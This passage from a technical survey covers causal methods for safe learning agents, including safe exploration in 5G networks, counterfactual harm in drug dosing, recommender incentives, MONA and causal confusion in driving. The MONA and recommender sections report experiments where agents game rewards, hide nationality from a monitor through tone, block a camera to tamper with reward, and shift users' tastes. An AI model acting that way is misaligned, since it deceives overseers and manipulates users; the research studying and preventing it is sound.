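β = 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/(1 − α)),

where t is the number of observations and γ measures how much they could reveal. With t = 10, α = 0.7 and γ = 1, κ is at least 113 standard deviations, even if B is zero. A setting that seemed certain to meet the specification would then enter the region only if s were below 0.002. Fiedler and colleagues report that implementations of similar methods usually use a constant such as 2 instead, and so lose the guarantee. COL's region grew within a few trials, so its experiments presumably also used a narrower margin than the proof requires.

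Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on how steeply performance can change, which engineers are more likely to know. Suppose throughput measures 8 Mbit/s at 1 core, the measurement is accurate to within 0.5 Mbit/s, and throughput can fall by at most 10 Mbit/s per core removed. Throughput will then be at least 5 Mbit/s anywhere between 0.75 and 1 core. This method needs no causal graph, but the engineer has to be right about the slope.

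### Simulation and testbed results

Hammar and colleagues first simulated a small system with two settings, processor and memory, and a limit on response time. COL made about six unsafe interventions before it converged, while two standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms each made more than 60,000. The comparison gives COL an advantage, because the other algorithms were searching for the policy that used the least processor and memory rather than mapping the safe region. It also provides little evidence about causal adjustment, because in this simulation the effect of a setting is the same as its plain association with response time in the records.

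In a second simulation, the load rose over time and COL made about 20 unsafe interventions. The published results list an 80% guarantee for this case, although the proof assumes that conditions do not change.

The main experiments ran on a testbed, not a live network. Two physical servers ran real 5G software, with simulated phones and virtual radio links. Hammar and colleagues collected 168 hours of monitoring data and then tested COL on two tasks.

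| | Computing power | Traffic steering |
|---|---|---|
| Settings to learn | Processor cores for six software units, 0.3 to 3 each | Load difference at which a busy cell hands a phone to its neighbour, 0 to 5 |
| Specification | Throughput above 5 Mbit/s each way and power below 95 watts | Variation in packet delay below 3.75 milliseconds |
| Range in the monitoring data | 0.6 to 1.0 cores | 0 to 5 |
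| Benefit of the causal prior | Little | About ten times as sample-efficient |

The causal prior helped only where the monitoring data covered the full range of settings. For computing power, COL had to make several unsafe interventions to learn about allocations outside the recorded range. As with the hospital's records, a causal graph can't make up for actions missing from the data.

Hammar and colleagues did not run the reinforcement learning algorithms on the testbed, because 60,000 interventions at 15 seconds each would have taken 250 hours. They compared COL with a version that had no causal prior.

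### If the graph is wrong

Suppose an automatic scaler gives a base station more cores when traffic is heavy, and half of all hours are busy. The scaler allocates 0.6 cores in 90% of quiet hours and 10% of busy ones. With 0.6 cores, the specification holds 98% of the time in quiet hours and 50% of the time in busy ones.

In the records, the specification holds in 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% = 93% of the hours with 0.6 cores. If the operator fixed the allocation at 0.6 cores, it would hold in 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 50% = 74% of hours. With δ = 0.8, this setting would be inside the region if judged by the first figure, but outside it if judged by the second.

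COL's behavior depends on the graph. If the graph has an arrow from traffic to the allocation and the records include traffic, COL adjusts for it and gets 74%. If that arrow is missing, COL does not adjust and uses 93%. If traffic is a hidden confounder and the graph shows it, the effect is not identifiable, so COL leaves the setting out of the initial region. If the graph omits the hidden confounder, COL again uses 93%. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use causal graphs to choose experiments, makes the same distinction. When the graph is correct, an effect that is not identifiable only leaves the method without useful prior knowledge, but a wrong graph can make the method give wrong estimates with high confidence.

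More monitoring makes this worse because the standard deviation shrinks around the wrong figure, and COL, which favours uncertain settings, is then unlikely to test this one. The proof does not rule out the error either. The difference between 93% and 74% is 0.19, so if s is 0.01, the assumption about smooth errors holds only if B is at least 19. A margin based on a B that large would exclude the setting, but an engineer who trusted the graph would have no reason to choose such a high value.

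An unnecessary arrow in the causal graph is usually less dangerous than a missing one, because it leads to extra adjustment or to the conclusion that an effect is not identifiable. This makes the initial safe region smaller and requires more trials.

Statistical tests can catch some arrows missing from the graph. If the graph has no path between traffic and the allocation, it implies that the two are independent, but they would be dependent in the scaler's records. Hammar and colleagues tested such independence relations on the testbed data and rejected none at the usual 5% level. This is useful evidence, but the tests can miss a hidden cause shared by a setting and the outcome it directly affects, because such a cause need not break any independence that the graph implies. A graph that fits a testbed may also be wrong for a live network where an automatic scaler chooses the settings.

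### Would a non-causal method do as well?

The tenfold gain isn't enough to answer this question, because the version of COL without a causal prior also didn't benefit from the 168 hours of monitoring data. A fairer baseline would start from the estimates of an ordinary regression fitted to the same data.

On this testbed, such a baseline might well match COL. During monitoring, the allocations and the steering threshold varied over set ranges while the load varied from 0 to 10 Mbit/s. If the settings varied independently of the load, as seems likely, the load could not confound their effects. The causal graph would matter more if the records came from a network whose operators or software had changed settings in response to traffic, as in the scaler example.

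Evidence from related methods is mixed. Huang and colleagues compared seven causal methods with an ordinary one on 13 datasets and found that strong non-causal baselines remained competitive in several settings. When they gave the methods a wrong graph or left out a variable, the rankings could change substantially.

A causal graph can also save trials by narrowing the search. *Constrained Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Aglietti, Malek and colleagues, 2023) does this when looking for the best intervention that meets given constraints. A setting need not be tested if no path of arrows leads from it to the outcome or to any constrained quantity. This too depends on the arrows being right, because a missing one could hide the fact that a setting breaks a constraint.

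Hammar and colleagues consider the work of drawing the graph justified because it significantly reduces the number of interventions COL needs. They expect most operators to know their networks' hardware and software well enough to draw one. But that knowledge may not cover every reason staff changed a setting.

### Explaining antenna-tilt agents

Research on explaining radio-network agents has so far mostly described their policies. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that tilt antennas up or down by one degree, or leave them alone, to balance coverage against signal quality. It uses an Ericsson simulator with seven base stations and 10,000 users.

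An operator can ask, "When will you uptilt?" A language model turns the question into a database query, and a separate program groups the matching records and fills in a template. The answer lists conditions, such as low throughput with interference below medium. Terra and colleagues also converted the answers into rules and checked them against the agents' recorded decisions. Four versions of the explanations matched those decisions 70% to 80% of the time.

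When the rules controlled the antennas, the version that matched the agents 80% of the time earned an average reward of 0.505, while one that matched them 70% of the time earned 0.544, close to the agents' 0.554. A set of rules can therefore control the antennas well even if it explains the agents' behavior less faithfully.

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan et al., 2026) describes how to convert neural policies into readable formulas and logical rules that can run a network directly, and reports implementing them on a live 5G testbed. The formulas and rules faithfully explain the converted policy's choices, but not necessarily those of the neural network it replaced.

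Neither approach explains how tilting an antenna affects coverage. For that, an operator needs a model of the network as well as a description of the policy. Terra and colleagues leave counterfactual explanations to future work. In *Explainable RL Using Causal Inference*, a project at IIT Madras in India, CeRAI plans to use causal models to explain how antenna-tilt agents behave when conditions change after training. It has not yet announced results.

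## Limits that need a causal model to state: drug doses and recommendations

The limits on cooling plants and radio networks apply to quantities that sensors record, such as water temperature or data rate. An engineer can state such a limit without a causal model, though one can help predict whether a policy will meet it. Other limits depend on why an outcome happened, and an engineer needs a causal model to state them.

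Suppose that 50 of 100 patients would survive without treatment. Drug A saves 10 of the other 50 and harms nobody. Drug B saves 15 of the other 50 but kills five patients who would have survived untreated. Either way, 60 patients survive, so a limit on deaths allows both drugs or neither. A limit such as "the drug may kill at most one patient in 100 who would otherwise have lived" allows drug A and forbids drug B. But this limit depends on what would have happened to the same patients without the drug, which no medical record contains.

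### Harm as a shortfall against a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. They started from a common definition in philosophy, under which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. A designer chooses a *default action* ā, such as no treatment, and a utility U that measures how well off the person is. If the agent took action a and outcome y followed, the harm is

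h(a, y) = Σ P(y* would have followed ā | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default could have produced. The maximum means that only shortfalls count, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

For the two drugs, let survival be worth 1 and death 0, with no treatment as the default.

| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Survival minus harm |
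|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Drug B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This is 0.10 for both drugs, so an agent that maximizes utility has no reason to prefer drug A. Their harm-averse agent instead maximizes

E[U] − λE[h],

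where λ is its *harm aversion*. It accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit. The last column of the table uses λ = 1. At that setting, drug B would have to save 20 patients instead of 15 to match drug A.

A designer who wants a firm limit instead of a penalty could cap E[h] at a set value, as in a constrained Markov decision process, and would need the same causal model to calculate E[h].

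Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. A risk-averse assistant might maximize the mean minus 0.004 times the variance. The extra $10 then scores 110 − 40 = 70, while cancelling scores 80, so the assistant cancels and costs Alice $20 on average. No other weight on the variance makes it choose the extra $10. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone chooses the extra $10, but only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20.

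For repeated decisions, Richens and colleagues suggest penalizing each step for any reward lost compared with the default action in the same state. This version compares only immediate rewards, so a drug whose damage appeared days later could go unpenalized.

### When conditions change

A designer might try to avoid counterfactuals by penalizing deaths after drug B more heavily than deaths after drug A, but this works only while drug B is the harmful one. Suppose the drugs' effects swap, so that drug A saves 15 patients and kills five, while drug B saves ten and kills none. Survival is still 60% with each drug, so retraining on new records would change nothing, and the agent would keep choosing drug A.

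Richens and colleagues prove that this problem affects every objective that depends only on recorded circumstances, actions and outcomes. Under some change in conditions, any such objective will favour an action that does more harm than an available alternative and has no higher expected utility. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, and a person who cares about the outcome as well as the choice of action. The harm-averse objective never favours a more harmful action unless it has a higher expected utility.

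However, the proof assumes the harm-averse agent has the correct causal model of the new conditions. An agent that had to learn its causal model from the records wouldn't notice the change either, because the records look the same before and after the swap. The harm-averse agent's advantage comes from extra knowledge, perhaps about how each drug kills, and someone has to supply that knowledge again whenever conditions change.

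### An experiment with an antipsychotic drug

Richens and colleagues tested their objective on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They used a published model, fitted to several randomized trials, that predicts how much a daily dose improves a patient's score on a standard symptom scale. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With a zero dose as the default and λ = 100, the best dose under their objective is 17.3 mg.

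Near its peak, the average effect barely changes with the dose, but expected harm rises steeply. Accepting a 0.2% smaller average effect halves the expected harm, and accepting a 2% smaller effect cuts it by 90%.

These are large reductions in a very small quantity. The paper's parameters imply an average improvement of about 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and an expected harm of about 0.005 points, which is why λ has to be so high to move the dose by 2 mg. The utility is the symptom score alone, so "harm" means symptoms worse than they would have been without the drug, and side effects don't count.

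The model compares the same patient on and off the drug by assuming that the patient's random variation would be the same at either dose. The trials cannot confirm this because each patient's outcome was observed under only one assigned treatment.

### What trials can show about harm

In the coin-toss trial described earlier, the death rates did not show which patients the treatment had saved. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calculated how much such data do reveal about the share of people harmed. If a fraction p₀ survive without a drug and p₁ survive with it, the share whom the drug kills lies between

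max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

A large trial of drug A or drug B would give p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.6. The share harmed could be as low as zero, because survival rose, or as high as 40%, because all of the 40% who died on the drug might have lived without it. This range is the same for both drugs and includes a limit of one in 100, so the trial cannot show whether either drug meets that limit.

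Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a reliable causal model could use the upper end of the range in place of the true harm. The agent would then always be at least as cautious as intended. In the example, each drug would score 0.60 − 0.40λ, compared with 0.50 for no treatment. With any λ above 0.25, the agent would withhold both drugs, and ten more patients in every 100 would die than if they had been treated.

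Recorded differences between patients can narrow the range. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients carry a gene variant, and drug B kills only carriers.

| | Patients | Survive untreated | Survive on drug B | Killed by drug B, from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 to 10 |
| Others | 80 | 40 | 55 | 0 to 25 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 60 | 5 to 35 |

The trial now proves that drug B kills at least five patients in 100 who would have lived, so it breaks the limit. Giving drug B only to the others would raise survival to 65 in 100. But that policy could still harm as many as 25 in 100, so the trial can't show that the policy meets the limit.

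Researchers can use good trial data to prove that a treatment harms some people, but they can rarely prove that it harms almost nobody. Kallus shows that the data determine the exact share of people harmed only if, in every group whose treatment changes, one of the two treatments has a certain outcome.

Kallus also applied the method to a large French trial in which unemployed people received standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Using characteristics recorded before the trial, Kallus found that the lower bound on the share of people harmed by this change was above zero, meaning that some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling. Without those characteristics, the lower bound was zero.

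### Disputes over the default

How much harm a drug does depends on the default it is compared with, so even a perfect causal model can't determine the harm by itself. If drug B is the standard treatment and a designer makes it the default, then by definition drug B harms nobody. Suppose the ten patients whom drug A saves are among the 15 whom drug B saves. Switching to drug A would spare the five patients whom drug B kills, but five others whom drug B would have saved would die. A harm-averse agent would now choose drug B.

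Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a similar case to object to default actions. A doctor follows the guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the guideline treatment is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that anyone asking whether the drug itself is harmful should compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection for someone judging a past case, who can try several baselines. But an agent needs a baseline before it acts, and the choice of baseline can determine which drug a patient gets.

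Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* instead, which is a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. Under their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

Beckers and colleagues use a test for causation that lets an analyst hold other facts as they were. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so a simple comparison of the two outcomes implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But if the analyst holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same conclusion by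 leaving the causal path through the cannonball out of the comparison. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller choose whichever paths give the desired answer.

Holding facts fixed can also lead to odd judgments of harm, as Richens and colleagues show with a drowning soldier. An officer does not attempt a rescue, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as harm.

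Under both definitions, whether a failure to act counts as harm depends on the default. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in European countries where they don't, although the causal facts are the same. Similarly, if the default for a sepsis agent is to withhold vasopressin, then waiting can never count as harm, however many patients the drug would have saved.

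The list of alternatives matters too. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, but its designers allow ten seconds for a driver to take over, so it steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was the collision, the definition counts Bob's injury as harm but not "strict" harm, because the collision would have been worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he would have avoided both obstacles, the injury counts as strict harm.

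Richens and colleagues' definition is more practical for an agent that chooses doses. The rival definition requires searching through every alternative action and every set of facts to hold fixed, which isn't feasible with continuous doses. Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant causal models to be small, which may be true for a court case but is less likely for an intensive-care patient.

A dosing system with a limit on harm would need a default, a value for every outcome including side effects, and a model of how individual patients respond to each dose. Neither of the sepsis agents described earlier has such a limit. Their rewards depend only on what the records contain, so they could not distinguish drug A from drug B.

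### Recommenders that change what people want

A related problem arises in article recommendation, where a system rewarded for each click can earn clicks by finding articles that users like or by changing users' tastes to be more predictable. A penalty on changes in taste would be hard to write, because tastes change anyway and someone would have to decide which changes are bad.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the system's incentive to change tastes. They call a variable such as taste *delicate* because it is hard to say what value it should have, and deliberately influencing it can easily do damage.

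Their method uses a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph that also marks which variables the agent decides and which it tries to maximize. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it could use that variable to get more reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains this as whether the agent would benefit from choosing how its decision affects the variable, separately from the decision's other effects. For a single decision, the diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward, but whether the incentive actually exists depends on the equations relating the variables.

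Here is a small example with made-up numbers. A news site chooses an article to show a user today, and its reward is the number of clicks today and tomorrow. Three paths lead from the article to the reward:

- article → click today
- article → loyalty → click tomorrow
- article → taste → click tomorrow

Loyalty is the chance that the user returns tomorrow. The site's owners are happy for the system to increase loyalty, but they want to protect the user's taste. Tomorrow, the system will show whichever topic the user then prefers. A cooking article doesn't change that taste, while a gossip article creates a strong taste for gossip.

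| | Cooking | Gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click today | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of returning tomorrow | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a click on return | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary expected reward | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.90 | 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| Expected reward with taste held at its default | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.90 | 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.75 |

An ordinary agent shows gossip, even though the user currently prefers cooking and is less likely to come back after reading gossip. It gains enough from changing the user's taste to make up for both losses.

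The last row uses a *path-specific objective*. For each action a, the agent calculates the reward it would get if the delicate variable Z took the value it would have had under a default action ā:

U(a, Z(ā)).

In the example, the default leaves taste unchanged, so the agent calculates as if the article had no effect on taste, although in the world it does. The agent then chooses cooking and still has a reason to earn loyalty.

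The calculation describes an impossible user who returns as often as someone who saw gossip but has the taste of someone who did not. In this two-day graph, experiments could still provide the numbers if the site measured loyalty and taste and nothing hidden affected both. Over a longer period, loyalty also affects taste, because users who return see more articles. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that experiments then cannot identify the path-specific effect, so a designer needs a simulator or stronger assumptions. They suggest setting the default by simulating how tastes would develop under a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how they change naturally, or freezing them at their current values.

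Earlier work applied the same idea to *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward, for example by covering a sensor. Here the reward mechanism is the delicate variable. One proposal has the agent judge future states by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function. Another, called decoupled approval, gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it took. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that both are path-specific objectives.

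### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tested their objective in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent using their objective, with the person's position as the delicate variable, takes the long route.

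They then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. After such an accident, it took the short route. The objective removes the agent's reason to push someone into the river but gives it no reason to be careful or to help the person get out.

The second test simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At intervals, the training procedure copied the recommenders with the most clicks and discarded the worst, which favoured those that made users loyal and predictable. All three ways of setting the default slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. As intended, loyalty changed about as much as before.

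Preferences still drifted, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics more often. The main objection to the approach is that an agent with no incentive to influence something can still influence it by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept this and say that their method is safe only where a variable is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. They consider this a reasonable assumption for the mechanism that computes a reward, but it failed for tastes in their own simulation. An operator who wants to keep changes in taste small would therefore also need to measure and limit those changes directly.

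A real recommender would need a causal graph of its users, a measure of their beliefs or tastes, and a decision about which influences are illegitimate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list all three as unsolved difficulties, and they ran their tests only in simulation.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, avoid the need to name a delicate variable by removing every path that runs through the future. Instead of the full return, MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximizes only

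rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as good.

Using an influence diagram, they prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has none. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what an action will achieve.

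Three experiments compared ordinary training with MONA. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the task. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so it scored well in training but badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

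The second experiment is the closest to a safety limit. A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so the model could gain by hiding the nationality in the rewritten text.

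The ordinary agent described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and almost never triggered the monitor. The monitor's penalty was based on the observed text, and the agent kept it close to zero while breaking the rule it was meant to enforce, that nationality must not affect the decision. To detect this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The MONA agent also performed about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

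The third experiment tested reward tampering in a simple grid world. An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward for both boxes, but the MONA agent did not.

The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used its result as the approval. The agent again learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summary. The more the approval depends on outcomes, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses the grid world to study how much dependence is safe.

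MONA doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the reward in a single step. A programming agent could write code that just returns the expected test answers, and a news site's agent could choose a misleading headline that earns an immediate click. Training with MONA also removes only the incentive for harmful multi-step plans, so a model might still pursue one for another reason, such as a tendency it acquired earlier. And because the overseer has to see the point of each action, the agent is unlikely to learn good strategies that would surprise people.

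A MONA system needs no causal model of its users or patients, but its overseer must predict which actions will turn out well. Its designers must also make each step too small to do unacceptable damage on its own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because better monitoring would probably catch their failures. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised violations would be intolerable.

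## Driving: wrong causes, tests before release and explanations

The agents described so far learned from a reward, but driving systems often learn by *imitation*, from records of what human drivers did. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers train a neural network to predict the driver's action from the sensor readings, then let its predictions control the car. The network can predict drivers' actions accurately and still drive badly, because a signal that merely accompanies braking may predict it as well as the cause does.

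### Braking because the brake light is on

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrated the error with a car whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can match the records by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, and the car does not stop for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has less information but drives well.

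Ordinary testing misses this error. Suppose the records contain ten moments a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for five seconds. The rule "do whatever you did a tenth of a second ago" is wrong at only two of the 600 moments in each minute, when the braking starts and when it stops. It is 99.7% accurate, even on new records from the same driver, but a moving car that follows it never brakes.

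de Haan and colleagues produced the error deliberately in five simulated tasks, including a car on a hill, a hopping robot and the video game Pong. In one version of each task, they added the expert's previous action to the inputs. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks with this extra input predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings kept back for testing. When they took control, they needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or failed completely.

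For driving itself, the paper relied on earlier results by Wang and colleagues from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path predicted human driving better than one that did not. But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, although results varied widely between runs. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues had not tested whether it was the cause.

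The remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed is to find out which inputs really cause the expert's actions.

1. They train one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden. Each choice of visible inputs represents a causal graph in which only those inputs affect the expert's action.
2. They let the network act with some inputs hidden and record the total reward. Alternatively, they ask an expert what to do in situations where the different graphs disagree most.
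3. They use the results to give each input a score, try the more promising graphs more often, and finally keep the best one.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible graphs, but this method estimates only one score per input. In the hill and robot tasks, it found the correct causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trial runs. It also helped in all three Atari games when it used rewards, but asking the expert did not work there.

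This remedy is harder to use on the road. A car would have to fail to brake to learn from reward that the dashboard light is the wrong cause, so engineers would need a simulator or a closed track. The method also works best when each input describes a separate feature of the scene, whereas a camera image mixes them. De Haan and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested their solution only in simplified settings.

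### The tail light the learner could not see

A learner can also lack an input that the driver used. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, considered drone recordings of motorway traffic, which capture the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights. The tail light of the car in front affects both how the human driver acts and whether accelerating is safe. Schulte and Poupart use this case as an example of a hidden confounder in offline learning.

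In the paper's numerical example, the driver always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. The correct action depends on both the tail light and the traffic. In recordings that show only the traffic, the driver accelerates half the time, whatever the traffic is. A policy that copies those frequencies perfectly therefore accelerates at random and earns 0.5 on average. No policy that doesn't observe the tail light can do better in this example, however many recordings it learns from.

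Zhang and colleagues prove when a causal graph guarantees that imitation will match the expert's performance. The learner needs a set of observed variables that, when held fixed, leave the action's own effect as the only connection between the action and the reward. Ordinary cloning works if the learner has every input the driver used. It can also work without the tail light if the light influences the driver but does not otherwise affect the outcome.

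In driving too, adding an observation can make the learned policy worse. In an experiment based on motorway recordings, the learner could also observe whether a car on the left was braking. Both the tail light and the weather affected that car's braking, and the weather also affected the reward. Holding the left car's braking fixed therefore created a misleading link between the driver's action and the reward. A policy that ignored the left car reproduced the driver's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a difference of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 for a policy that used every input.

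A camera inside the car can easily record the tail light. Human drivers also respond to cues that are harder to capture, such as a pedestrian's glance, and an engineer has to know about them to draw the right causal graph.

### Shortcuts in later driving systems

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identified repeating past actions as the most common form of causal confusion. To counter it, the paper trains the policy against a second network trained to predict the misleading signal. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) looked for a solution that uses only recorded demonstrations, since trying out policies can be costly and dangerous. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly warns that delayed measurements can improve predictions in training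 but mislead the policy when the way people take the measurements changes.

Some driving benchmarks have rewarded the shortcut. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), a simple planner scored competitively on nuScenes, a widely used dataset, using only the navigation command and the car's own motion and past path, without camera images. It could do so because the test compared each planned path with the human driver's, and a car's recent motion is a good guide to its next few seconds. Newer benchmarks remove scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed constant, or run simulations in which the planner's actions change what happens next.

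Driving systems do much worse when their actions affect what happens next. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes this drop to causal confusion. Its method outperformed earlier ones on Bench2Drive, a simulated test with interactive traffic, but succeeded in only 48.64% of cases. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) plans one path from the scene and another mainly from the car's own motion, then combines them, which reduced reliance on the car's motion as a shortcut. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) still described shortcut learning as an open challenge. These are research systems, so their scores do not show how well the cars that companies operate perform.

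### Changing the traffic before the policy acts

A learned policy that handled its training traffic may fail when another driver does something unusual. *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (Hart and Knoll, 2020) proposed testing for this while the car is driving, before letting the policy act. Hart and Knoll used reinforcement learning to train a policy in BARK, a traffic simulator, to merge onto a motorway. The reward was +10 for reaching the target lane and −10 for a collision, with smaller terms for progress and smooth driving. The trained policy succeeded in 32% of runs and crashed in 48%.

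Their check has four steps.

1. Copy the current traffic into a simulation.
2. For each nearby vehicle in turn, create three versions of the scene. In these, the vehicle slows down at 2 m/s², keeps its speed or accelerates at 2 m/s².
3. Let the learned policy drive for one simulated second in every version.
4. If the share of versions with a collision is at or below a threshold, let the policy drive. Otherwise, hand control to a conventional rule-based driver.

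With the threshold at zero, the learned policy was in control 76% of the time. The car reached its goal in 99.8% of runs and had no collisions. Hart and Knoll tested each threshold in only 250 runs, so the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. They did not report how often the conventional driver would have succeeded alone, so the learned policy's contribution is unclear.

The results also depend on a favourable test. The "actual" traffic was simulated, with random starting positions and other cars following a rule-based model. The check could therefore copy the scene exactly, whereas a real car can only estimate where other vehicles are and how they move.

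In each altered scene, the learned policy reacts to the traffic as usual, but the neighbouring vehicle with the changed behaviour does not react to anything. Hart and Knoll chose this to isolate the direct effect of that vehicle's behaviour on the policy. It can make the check too strict, because a real driver approaching from behind would usually brake, or too lenient, because some drivers speed up to close a gap when they see another car trying to merge.

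One second is a short time to look ahead. A car that slows at 2 m/s² ends up only one metre behind where it would have been at constant speed after one second, but nine metres behind after three, so a longer simulation would test the policy much harder. Real drivers can also brake far more sharply than 2 m/s².

A threshold above zero has the same problem as limits on averages. With four nearby vehicles there are 12 altered scenes, so a collision in one of them gives a rate of 8.3%. A threshold of 10% would let the policy drive even if it always crashed when the car in front slowed down. Even with a threshold of zero, the check covers only three behaviours per vehicle, while a formal shield covers everything its model allows.

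Hart and Knoll call these scenes counterfactual, but they answer "what if" questions about the next second, not hindsight questions.

The same simulations show which vehicles influence the policy. Hart and Knoll measured how far the merging car's path moved when they changed each neighbour's behaviour, and found that the car responded to every neighbour. If a policy did not respond when the car in front braked, an engineer would have reason to suspect that it had learned the wrong cause.

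### Explaining why one driver reacted to another

*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) uses a similar comparison to explain behaviour after the fact. In its example, a green car slowed down because a red one overtook it, and the explanation adds that green "wishes to prioritise safety". The method calculates the cause and the motive separately.

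To estimate what the green driver wanted, the method simulates other actions the driver could have taken. It assigns a high reward to actions whose results resemble what the driver did and a low reward to the rest. A linear regression then fits these rewards using lane changes, following distance, higher or lower speed, and collision forces. The fitted weights form the driver's *reward profile* at that moment.

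The method uses a structural causal model of the vehicles to plan green's action twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a scene where red continued its previous action instead of overtaking. If the two plans differ by more than a threshold, the method counts red's overtaking as a cause of green's action.

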